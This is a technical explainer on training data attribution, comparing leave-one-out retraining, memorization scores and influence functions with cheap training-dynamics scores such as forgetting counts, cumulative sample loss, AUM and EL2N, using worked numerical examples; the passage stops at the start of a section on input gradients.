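# Training-dynamics scores as cheap substitutes for influence functions and retraining

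## What influence functions and retraining measure, and what they cost

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect a model. Engineers use it to find mislabelled data, decide which data to discard, trace a wrong answer back to its source, and judge how much of a private record a model has retained. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results, which takes a great deal of compute. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, use calculus to estimate the difference without retraining, but they also take a lot of compute for large models. Training-dynamics scores take much less. They are calculated from the records of a single training run, for instance from how high the loss on each example stayed from one pass to the next. Whether they can replace influence functions or retraining depends first on what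 those two methods measure.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the simplest case, its training examples are inputs with labels, such as a photograph labeled "cat". The loss on an example measures how badly the model does on it. It is close to zero when the model confidently gives the right label and large when the model confidently gives a wrong one. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training. The starting parameters and the order of the batches are random, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat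 different models.

The leave-one-out effect of an example is the change in a model's output after retraining without that example. Training runs differ by chance, so comparing one run with the example to one without it is weak evidence of the effect. The effect is the difference between the average output over many runs with the example and the average over many runs without it.

### One number per example, or one per pair

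Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) used the leave-one-out effect to define what it is for a learning algorithm to memorize a label. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, then measured it on real image collections. The memorization score of an example is

P(the model predicts its label, trained with the example) − P(the model predicts its label, trained without it).

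Suppose models predict an example's label in 95% of runs that train on it and 20% of runs that don't. The score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so most of the models' success on that example comes from training on it. If models get an ordinary photograph right 99% of the time with it in the training set and 98% without it, its score is 0.01. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A model can fit that label if the picture is in the training set, and would never predict it otherwise. Rare but correctly labelled examples get high scores for the same reason. A low score can mean either that models predict the label without training on the example or that they fail to learn it even when they do train on it (10% with, 8% without, say).

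The memorization score is a form of self-influence, which is the effect of an example on the model's output for that same example. Cross-influence uses the same formula but measures the effect on the model's output for a different example. A training set of n examples has n self-influences but a cross-influence for every pair. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, therefore has half a billion cross-influences between its 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

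Self-influence is useful for finding label errors, or records that a model has stored more or less individually. Explaining a particular wrong prediction requires cross-influence, which measures how much each training example pushed the model towards that prediction. An example with high self-influence doesn't necessarily have high cross-influence. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 18,099 training images with memorization scores above 0.25, but only 1,015 pairs in which one of those images raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by 0.15 or more. At most about 6% of the memorized images therefore had an effect that large on any test image of their class.

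Near-duplicates can also give a record low influence even when the model reproduces it closely. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model of 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. They then computed the influence of every record on every other, defined as the drop in loss that a record causes. Unique records had an average self-influence of 1.410, while records with four near-copies in the set averaged 0.495. Yet the models reproduced the answers of the near-copied records more closely, with a BLEU score (a measure of overlap between two texts) of 0.363 against 0.070. The lower influence is correct, because removing one record changes little when four near-copies remain, but it makes leave-one-out influence a poor guide to whether text can be extracted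 from the model.

### Estimating the scores by training on random subsets

The fraction of successes over k training runs estimates the probability of success with an error that shrinks as 1/√k, so getting the estimate's standard deviation down to σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs. Direct leave-one-out retraining needs a new set of runs for each example removed, or about n/σ² runs for n examples. For 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, that is about five million runs.

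Feldman and Zhang avoided this by leaving out many examples at once. They trained a model on a random 70% of the training set, and repeated the procedure thousands of times with new random subsets. Each example is then in the training data of about 70% of the models, and its estimated memorization score is the success rate on it of the models trained with it minus that of the models trained without it. The other examples also vary between models, but at random, so their effects average out. Every model therefore contributes to the estimate for every example, and about 1/σ² models are enough, regardless of n. Cross-influence can be estimated from the same models with little extra computation, by running the test examples through them.

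They also proved a bound. With t models, and p the smaller of the included and excluded fractions, the expected squared error is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2.

The experiments used 4,000 models each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 2,000 for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. With p = 0.3, the bound limits the typical error to 0.035 for 4,000 models and 0.049 for 2,000.

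Feldman and Zhang report that each CIFAR-100 model took about four hours to train on one graphics processor, which comes to about 16,000 processor-hours for all 4,000 models. Each ImageNet model took about 50 hours on eight processors, or roughly 800,000 processor-hours for all 2,000. These image classifiers were modest in size by present standards, and it would be impractical to train a large language model 2,000 times to find out which documents it memorized.

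To save computation, the estimator measures an example's average effect on models trained on 70% of the data, which is close but not identical to its leave-one-out effect on the full set. If an example has only a few look-alikes, a subset will sometimes omit them all, so the example probably looks somewhat more memorized than it would in the full set. Larger subsets would reduce this gap, but fewer models would then lack any given example.

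Feldman and Zhang tried to shorten the computation by training a network once on all the data, then retraining only its last layer on the random subsets. This cut the training time by a factor of 720, but it found only 38 examples with memorization scores above 0.25, while full retraining had found 18,099. Most of the memorization had already happened in the earlier layers, which were trained on every example.

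Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, defined the C-score (C for consistency) as the expected accuracy on an example that was absent from training, averaged over training subsets of many sizes. The C-score is closely related to the memorization score but omits accuracy on the example when it is in the training set. They trained 2,000 models at each of nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. They calculated that the full set of estimates for CIFAR-10 would take more than two trillion models if models weren't shared between examples. For ImageNet, the full set required too much computation even with sharing, so they trained 2,000 models at only the 70% size.

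At any one subset size, the C-score is the "trained without it" probability in the memorization score. Networks usually fit nearly all their training data, so the "trained with it" probability is close to 1 and the memorization score is roughly 1 minus the C-score. In the worked case above, where the probability without the example is 0.20, the exact memorization score is 0.75 and the approximation gives 0.80. The approximation fails for examples that the model can't fit even when trained on them, because both their C-score and their memorization score are low. The C-score also differs in being averaged over subset sizes, so an example that models get right after training on a tenth of the data scores higher than one that needs nine tenths. Jiang and colleagues also looked for substitutes for the C-score that take less compute, and had most success with how early in training the model learns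 an example.

### Influence functions

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied a classical statistical result to the leave-one-out effect. They first work out how the parameters would move if an example z were given slightly more weight in training, rather than deleted.

Write R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples at parameters θ, L(z, θ) for the loss on z, and θ̂ for the trained parameters, which minimize R. Adding a small weight ε to z changes the quantity to minimize into R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ. At a minimum the slopes are all zero, so

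∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient. When ε is small Δ is small too, and to first order ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) equals ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which records how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was already a minimum. Dropping products of ε and Δ leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and hence

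Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Each example carries a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε = −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient of the loss on some other example q gives the influence function:

change in the loss on q when z goes ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A positive value means the model would do worse on q without z. Koh and Liang's formula gives the effect of adding weight to z, so its sign is the opposite. Setting q = z gives self-influence.

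A toy case shows how good the approximation is under favorable conditions. Suppose the data are nine zeros and a 10, and the model is one number θ with loss ½(θ − x)² on each x. Training gives the mean, θ̂ = 1, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is 1 − 10 = −9, so the formula predicts that deleting the 10 will move θ by −0.9. Deleting it actually moves θ by −1, since the mean of nine zeros is 0. With a thousand data points, the error would be negligible.

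The inverse Hessian distinguishes this from a plain comparison of gradients. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training points to the removal of z. If z's gradient lies in a direction where the loss on the other data barely changes, removing z moves the parameters a lot, and its influence is large. If thousands of other examples have gradients in the same direction, its influence is small.

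The derivation needs a loss with second derivatives, parameters exactly at a minimum, and a positive definite Hessian, meaning that the average loss curves upward in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate these conditions, because engineers rarely train them to convergence and their loss surfaces have flat and downward-curving directions. The standard fix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that never represents downward curvature, and to add a small constant to its diagonal, which is called damping. The resulting matrix can be inverted, but the formula then estimates a slightly different quantity, and on deep networks its estimates can differ greatly from the results of retraining. In *SoK*, a survey of memorization research, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) preferred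 retraining for measuring memorization wherever the budget allows it.

The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries. With n training examples, building and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is impractical when p is in the millions or more. Koh and Liang avoided forming the matrix. Multiplying the Hessian on one example by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient, and an iterative method can use many such products to approximate H⁻¹ times a vector. LiSSA, the iterative method in common use, often needs thousands of products, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025). The main alternative, EK-FAC, approximates the curvature layer by layer with pairs of much smaller matrices, which take a couple of passes over the training data to fit. According to the history in *A Dual Representation of Influence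 Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026), EK-FAC extended influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

Even when the curvature is approximated with less computation, influence functions still need the training gradients. Each prediction under study has to be compared with the gradient of every training example, so those gradients must be either stored or recomputed for each new query. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) puts the size of one example's gradient at 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. Gradients for a million examples would fill 16 petabytes, which is why researchers try to compress them.

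The compute required also depends on which kind of influence one wants. To explain one prediction, an iterative method computes H⁻¹∇L(q) once and then compares it with every training gradient. Self-influence needs a separate inverse-Hessian product for each example, because each example takes the place of q. Ranking a training set of n examples therefore takes n of these products, which is a large part of the appeal of scores that can be computed during ordinary training.

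### Measures of agreement

To say that a cheap score tracks an expensive one requires a measure of agreement, and the choice matters more than one might think.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of their ranks, so it depends only on their order. The lists 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 10, 100, 1000 have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.82. Spearman is the natural choice when the aim is a ranking, but it weighs the whole list evenly, so a score can do well on it while misordering the top 1%, which may be the only part anyone inspects. The sign of the correlation also matters, because a good substitute for the memorization score should correlate negatively with the C-score.

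Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Unlike Pearson correlation, it does not subtract each list's average first, so two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even when their orders differ. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 are in opposite order and have a Pearson correlation of −1, but their cosine similarity is 0.71. A high cosine similarity between two sets of positive scores is therefore weak evidence that they rank examples alike. It is more informative for gradients, whose entries can be positive or negative. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale gradients to unit length before comparing them, which turns an influence score into a cosine similarity and stops a few examples with huge gradients from dominating.

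AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a label is wrong. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" example scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" example. If two mislabelled examples score 9 and 4 and three clean ones score 5, 2 and 1, the mislabelled example scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

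The usual measure of how well a method estimates cross-influence is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, building on *Datamodels* (2022), in which Ilyas and colleagues learned to predict a model's output from the list of examples in its training subset. To compute the LDS, the model is retrained on random subsets of the training data. The attribution method predicts the output for each subset by summing its scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the real outputs, averaged over test examples.

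Take four training examples a, b, c and d, with influence scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2 on the model's confidence in some test prediction:

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 | 2.0 |
| a, c | 3 | 2.4 |
| b, c | 1 | 0.9 |
| b, d | −1 | 0.1 |

The method swaps the top two subsets and ranks the rest correctly. With four items and two rank errors of 1, Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Real evaluations are much larger. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, uses 100 subsets, each with half the data.

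The LDS tests claims about single examples by removing half the data, because the effect of one example is often small beside the difference between two runs on identical data. Dropping thousands at once produces a change large enough to see, but noise between runs still lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) showed in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that this noise multiplies the Pearson version of the LDS by 1/√(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of runs per subset and λ is the variance between runs divided by the variance between subsets. For a small network on CIFAR-10, they estimated λ at 3.43 for the median test example. With the customary five runs per subset, a perfect attribution method would score about 0.77 on that example. On their sentence-pair task, where λ was 0.19, it would score 0.98. An LDS of 0.5 is therefore a better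 result on CIFAR-10 than on the sentence-pair task.

The LDS also evaluates scores by adding them up, and individual scores can't express an effect that two examples have only in combination. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), which scores groups of examples, one predictor's correlation with retrained outputs was 0.738 when it predicted the output for each subset directly, and 0.386 when it had to use additive scores.

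The LDS tests only cross-influence. A score with a single number per example orders subsets the same way for every test prediction, so a poor LDS isn't evidence that it ranks examples badly by memorization. Evaluating that ranking requires comparing the score with memorization scores or C-scores from retraining.

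## Scores computed from losses and predictions during training

When a classifier trains on an example, it assigns a probability to each class. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability of the given label. Training computes these values once per epoch for every example, and most training code discards them. Loss-based and prediction-based scores summarize each example's history of these values as a single number.

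A score computed from an example's losses or predictions during training describes the model's output on that example, so at best it can replace a self-influence score. It also can't fully replace the memorization score, which compares the model's output on an example when trained with and without it. The example normally stays in the training set for the whole run, so the score covers only training with it.

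The differences between the scores are easiest to see on a small made-up case. Suppose there are two classes, so that a prediction is correct when p is above 0.5, and four training examples have these values of p at six checkpoints:

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rare but correct | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
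| Mislabelled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Unstable | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The model gets all four right in the end, with final losses of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.11. These losses alone would make the unstable example look hardest, but the difference is tiny. In real networks, too, the loss is more informative earlier in training. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) compared several measures of difficulty on CIFAR-10. The training loss of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, correlated well with the other measures at epoch 10 but not after 180 epochs, presumably because it was by then close to zero for every image.

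### Counting right and wrong answers

The simplest score is the cumulative binary training loss, which is the fraction of recorded epochs in which the model got the example wrong:

(1/E) × (number of epochs, out of E, with a wrong prediction).

Jiang and colleagues tracked the opposite, the accuracy on each example averaged from the start of training to the current epoch. The four examples score 0, 0.5, 0.83 and 0.5. The rare and unstable examples tie at 0.5, and ties are common when runs are short. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the same fraction, which they called correctness, while training a language model for six epochs on about 549,000 sentence pairs. With six epochs, the fraction can take only seven values.

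Learning time is the epoch at which the model learns an example, but researchers define it differently. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) uses the earliest epoch from which the model always classifies the example correctly, as do Wu and colleagues. *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of finding mislabelled and duplicate examples, and one of its baselines uses a looser definition, the first epoch with a correct prediction, even if later predictions are wrong. The paper illustrates this with a 12-epoch history in which the model is wrong three times, right twice, wrong once, right twice, wrong once and then right three times. Counting from zero, the looser definition gives epoch 3 and the stricter one gives epoch 9. The unstable example above has a learning time of 2 on the looser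 definition and 6 on the stricter one, the same as the mislabelled example. In their own theory and the experiments that test it, Ravikumar and colleagues use a third definition, which depends on how sharply the loss responds to small changes in the input rather than on whether predictions are correct. A poor result for "learning time" may therefore apply to only one of these definitions.

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues counted each example's forgetting events, which occur when the model's prediction is correct at one training step and wrong at the next. Checking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images after every update would mean hundreds of extra passes over the data per epoch, so they checked an example only when it came up in a batch. For each example, the code stores whether the last prediction was correct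 and a count of forgetting events, both initially zero. Each time the example comes up, the code adds 1 to the count if the prediction has gone from right to wrong, then stores the new result. The count is a lower bound, since the model may forget an example and relearn it between two appearances.

A model can't forget an example before it has learned it, so counting forgetting events can understate the difficulty of the hardest examples. In the made-up case, the unstable example has two forgetting events and the others have none, so the mislabelled example ties with the easy one. Toneva and colleagues partly address this by ranking examples that the model never learns as if it had forgotten them infinitely often. That rule would have ranked the mislabelled example first if training had stopped at checkpoint 5. But at checkpoint 6 the model predicts that example's given label for the first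 time, so the example ties for last.

Longer runs reduce the problem, because the model has time to learn the hard examples and forget them again. When Toneva and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of CIFAR-10, the most forgotten examples were mislabelled, and the model forgot every mislabelled example at least once. Jiang and colleagues still found that forgetting counts took more epochs than the other scores to reach their best agreement with the C-score, and suspected that this problem was the cause.

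### Averaging probabilities, losses and margins

Counting right and wrong answers discards the difference between a probability of 0.49 and one of 0.01. Swayamdipta and colleagues kept it. At the end of each epoch they recorded p_e, the probability of the given label, and computed two statistics over E epochs:

confidence μ = (1/E) Σ p_e

variability σ = √[(1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²].

A "data map" plots training examples by confidence and variability. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous.

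Mean confidence for the four examples is 0.903, 0.545, 0.257 and 0.533, so the mislabelled one stands out clearly. The unstable example ranks only third in variability, at 0.24, behind the mislabelled one at 0.34 and the rare one at 0.33. Variability is a standard deviation, which ignores the order of the numbers, so a single climb from 0.02 to 0.95 produces a higher score than repeated swings between 0.3 and 0.7. The "ambiguous" region of a data map can therefore contain examples that the model learned late and then retained. When Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in a set of commonsense questions and retrained, the model's confidence on the flipped examples mostly fell, with some movement towards higher variability.

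Cumulative sample loss (CSL), which Ravikumar and colleagues introduced, is the sum of the losses:

CSL = Σ −ln p_e.

The easy example has a CSL of 0.51 + 0.11 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01, or about 0.70. The rare example has a CSL of 5.32, the mislabelled one 14.09 and the unstable one 4.43. Ravikumar and colleagues also proved theorems that relate CSL to memorization, under assumptions about how training behaves.

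CSL and mean confidence use the same inputs but rank the rare and unstable examples differently, because CSL takes the logarithm of p. Halving p always adds 0.69 to the loss, whether p falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01, so CSL gives a lot of weight to epochs in which the model gave the label a very low probability. The rare example started at 0.1, while the unstable one never went below 0.3, so CSL rates the rare one as harder. This weighting helps with label errors, where the model is often confident of a different class, but it also makes CSL sensitive to extreme values. One epoch at p = 0.0001 adds 9.2, which is more than the rare example's total for the whole run.

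All of these scores require the given label. Jiang and colleagues also tried two that don't: the highest probability the model gives to any class, and the entropy of its prediction, which is low when the model is confident. On CIFAR-10 both did only slightly worse than the probability of the given label, but they would be a bad choice for finding label errors. At checkpoint 1 the model gives the mislabelled example's other class a probability of 0.98, so its highest probability is already larger than the easy example's 0.6. Averaged over the six checkpoints, the highest probabilities for the two examples are 0.89 and 0.90, so the mislabelled example looks easy.

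The area under the margin (AUM) uses logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities in its last step. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the margin at an epoch as the logit of the given label minus the largest of the other logits. The margin is positive when the network predicts the given label and negative when it predicts a different one. AUM is the average margin over the epochs, and low values suggest a wrong label.

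With two classes, the margin M is ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives AUMs of 3.22, 0.42, −1.73 and 0.22. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−M)), so AUM and CSL both summarize the margin. The loss approaches zero as the margin grows but never becomes negative, so CSL can only rise, and later epochs can't make up for a bad start. The margin has no upper limit, so a few very confident epochs can cancel out earlier mistakes in AUM. The rare example, which finishes at p = 0.97, therefore looks easier than the unstable one by AUM and harder by CSL.

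To choose a cut-off in the ranking below which examples count as mislabelled, Pleiss and colleagues plant some label errors of their own. They add a fake class to the c real ones and move a random 1/(c + 1) of the training examples into it, which is about 4,100 images out of 45,000 for CIFAR-10. The network can get these right only by memorizing them. They then treat any other example as mislabelled if its AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of the planted examples' AUMs. Because the planted examples lose their original labels, the procedure needs a second run with different planted examples to cover the whole dataset. Both runs stop when the learning rate, the size of the training steps, would first drop. This is before the network memorizes the difficult examples and about halfway through normal training, so the two runs together take about as much compute as one full run.

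### Scores that need more than one run

EL2N, short for error L2-norm, replaces the average over epochs with an average over runs. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted to identify important examples within a few epochs, so that later models could train on less data. They derived EL2N as an approximation to GraNd, a score based on the size of an example's gradient. At a chosen epoch, let **p** be the list of predicted probabilities and **y** a list with 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. Then

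EL2N = average over runs of ‖**p** − **y**‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 for a perfectly confident correct prediction and √2, or about 1.41, for a perfectly confident wrong one. The way the model spreads its remaining probability matters too. If p is 0.2 in a ten-class problem, EL2N is 1.13 when the other 0.8 is all on one class and 0.84 when it is spread evenly over nine. CSL and mean confidence treat the two cases alike.

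An EL2N score from a single run depends heavily on the checkpoint at which it is computed. With two classes the error norm is √2 × (1 − p), so at checkpoint 2 the rare example scores 1.13 and the unstable one 0.42. At checkpoint 3 their order reverses, with the rare example at 0.85 and the unstable one at 0.99. These swings would fall at different times in other runs, so averaging over runs largely removes them. Paul and colleagues averaged ten runs, and found that scores from a single network were worse at choosing which data to keep. Their main comparison with forgetting counts used EL2N at epoch 20. Ten runs of 20 epochs total 200 epochs, the same as the single run in which Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events on CIFAR-10. EL2N therefore saves no total compute over a score from one complete run, although its ten short runs can go in parallel.

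Averaging over runs is optional for the other scores, but it makes them steadier. The forgetting counts of Toneva and colleagues had an average Pearson correlation of 0.892 between single runs, and the totals from two groups of five runs had a correlation of 0.976. Swayamdipta and colleagues report average correlations of at least 0.75 between single runs for confidence and variability. Wu and colleagues averaged learning times over five runs.

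Second-split forgetting time requires a second stage of training. Maini and colleagues divide the training set into two random halves and train a model on the first until it classifies all of it correctly. They then continue training it on the second half alone, testing it on the first half after every epoch. An example's score is the earliest epoch of this second stage from which the model always misclassifies it. Many examples have no finite score, because the model keeps getting them right. Scoring the second half requires repeating the procedure with the halves swapped, so scoring the full set takes twice the compute of ordinary training.

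The second stage shows how much the model retains about an example after training on it stops, which records of ordinary training don't show. If a picture of a bird is labelled "dog", pictures in the second half teach the model that such things are birds, and it soon stops predicting "dog". Maini and colleagues found that models forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, and didn't forget examples that were merely complex. The score had little to do with how common an example's subgroup was. This is useful for finding label errors, since most other scores are high for rare examples as well. But it makes the score a worse substitute for the memorization score, which is high for rare examples.

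### Why thresholds are noisy and sums are smoother

The calculations for the four examples, together with EL2N from a single run, come out as follows:

| Score | Easy | Rare | Mislabelled | Unstable | Ranked hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 | Unstable |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Unstable |
| Learning time (first correct) | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | Mislabelled |
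| Learning time (correct from then on) | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Cumulative binary loss | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | Mislabelled |
| Mean confidence | 0.903 | 0.545 | 0.257 | 0.533 | Mislabelled |
| Variability | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.24 | Mislabelled |
| AUM | 3.22 | 0.42 | −1.73 | 0.22 | Mislabelled |
| EL2N at checkpoint 2 | 0.14 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 0.42 | Mislabelled |
| CSL | 0.70 | 5.32 | 14.09 | 4.43 | Mislabelled |

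A small change in p can change the forgetting count if p crosses the threshold for a correct prediction. If p falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss rises by 0.04 and CSL barely changes, but the prediction goes from right to wrong and the forgetting count rises by one. With more than two classes, the threshold depends on the probabilities of the other classes. At checkpoint 3, the rare example has a probability of 0.4, which is enough for a correct prediction if no other class has more, so the prediction could be right or wrong depending on how the model divides the other 0.6.

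Learning time is also fragile because it depends on a single threshold crossing. Suppose that in a 200-epoch run the model gets an example right from epoch 10 onwards, except at epoch 190. Under the stricter definition, that one error moves the learning time from 10 to 191. The cumulative binary loss also uses a threshold, but the error raises it by only 1/200 because the score averages over all 200 epochs.

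Averaging over epochs reduces noise much as averaging over runs does. If the noise in each of T epochs were independent, averaging would reduce it by a factor of √T, but neighbouring epochs aren't independent, so the real gain is smaller. Pleiss and colleagues show the effect with one clean and one mislabelled CIFAR-10 image, whose raw margins cross several times during training, while their running averages separate after the first few epochs and stay apart. Ravikumar and colleagues also give noise reduction as the reason for preferring a sum of losses to a learning or forgetting time. Jiang and colleagues found that averages taken from the start of training were more stable than single-epoch values and agreed better with the C-score.

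Forgetting counts still reflect more than noise. Toneva and colleagues measured how much forgetting happens by chance by shuffling the gradients, which kept the updates at a realistic size but gave them no useful direction. Examples then had at most two forgetting events, and usually fewer than one. The examples that models forgot most often were also misclassified by wider margins when forgotten (a rank correlation of −0.74 between the count and the average margin), so most of the events can't have been small drops in the probability of the correct class, such as from 0.51 to 0.49.

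### Logged losses and recomputed losses

Losses and predictions can be recorded in two ways, which give different results. One is to log the prediction for each example when its batch is used in training, as Toneva and colleagues did. The other is to save a checkpoint and run the whole training set through it, as Swayamdipta and colleagues did at the end of each epoch.

Losses logged during training are computed with different parameters, because the model is updated after each batch. With 50,000 examples and batches of 128, an epoch has 391 updates, so the losses on the last batch are computed after 390 more updates than those on the first. Early in training, when losses fall fast, an example can look easier just because it came up late in the epoch. Reshuffling the data every epoch evens this out over a long run, but less well over five or six epochs. Computing the losses at a checkpoint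 avoids the problem, because every example is evaluated with the same parameters.

Logged predictions and end-of-epoch checkpoints also differ in how recently the model has trained on the example. A logged prediction is made just before the model updates on the example, on average a full epoch after its previous update on that example. At an end-of-epoch checkpoint the average gap is half an epoch, and the model has only just trained on the examples in the final batches, which may make them look better learned than they are.

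Engineers also add random distortions during training. The usual recipe for CIFAR crops and flips each image at random, and many networks use dropout, which switches off random units. A logged loss includes the effects of these distortions. Recomputing the loss with them turned off removes a source of noise but measures the model on a slightly different input from the one it trained on.

Some scores leave no choice. EL2N needs the same epoch's parameters for every example, and in second-split forgetting the examples under test no longer appear in any batch. Both therefore require separate passes over the data. The others can use either source:

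| Score | Kept for each example | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | Last result and a count | None |
| Learning time | Last epoch with an error | None |
| Cumulative binary loss | Number of errors | None |
| Confidence and variability | Sum of p and sum of p² | None |
| AUM | Sum of margins | None to rank; two half-length runs for a cut-off |
| EL2N | Error norm at one early epoch | About ten short runs |
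| Second-split forgetting | Last second-stage epoch with a correct answer | A second stage, then both stages again with the halves swapped |
| CSL | Sum of losses | None |

Storage is negligible. At four bytes each, the running totals for a million examples take up 4 megabytes.

Ravikumar and colleagues measure compute in forward passes. A prediction takes one, and computing the gradient takes about two more, so ordinary training takes about three per example per epoch. Logging the losses that training already computes adds no passes, and they call CSL free in this sense. Their formula sums the loss over every update, which would require a forward pass over the entire dataset at each update. The free version uses one loss per example per epoch. Recomputing the losses after every epoch adds one forward pass per example, which increases training compute by about a third. Recomputing them at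 only six checkpoints of a 200-epoch run adds about 1%.

Sparse checkpoints can miss a lot, however. If only checkpoints 2, 4 and 6 of the made-up run had been kept, the unstable example would have had probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, and no forgetting events. With only 1, 3 and 5, its probability would have stayed at 0.3, and the model would seem never to have learned it. Its CSL would be 0.82 in the first case and 3.61 in the second, which would rank it below the rare example in the first case and above it in the second. The mislabelled example has the highest CSL in both cases.

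## Scores computed from gradients during training

The loss on an example depends on both the model's parameters and the example itself, so it has two gradients. Training uses the parameter gradient to update the model. The input gradient measures how the loss would change with a small change to each number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel in a photograph.

A classifier with a single weight w shows the difference. Suppose it gives the label of an input x the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), so the loss is −ln p. Then

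parameter gradient = −(1 − p)x

input gradient = −(1 − p)w.

The parameter gradient and the input gradient both shrink towards zero as the model becomes confident of the label, so they carry much the same information as the loss. But the parameter gradient also grows with the size of the input, and the input gradient grows with the size of the weights.

### Why input gradients are nearly free

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, works from the last layer of the network back to the first. When it reaches a layer, it has a list δ_j for each example j in the batch, which records how the loss on that example would change with each of the layer's outputs. If the layer multiplies its inputs a_j by a table of weights W, then

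gradient with respect to W, for the whole batch = Σ_j δ_j a_jᵀ

gradient with respect to a_j = Wᵀδ_j.

Training needs only the sum of the gradients over a batch, which standard software computes in one matrix multiplication without computing each example's gradient separately. To get the separate gradients, the software has to either store a full-sized gradient for every example or process the examples one at a time, which wastes most of a graphics processor's capacity. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the separate gradients for a batch of 128 would contain 1.4 billion numbers.

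The gradient with respect to a_j, by contrast, is already separate for each example, because backpropagation uses it to compute the gradients of the previous layer. At the first layer, a_j is the input itself, so one more multiplication gives the input gradient, which has 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR image.

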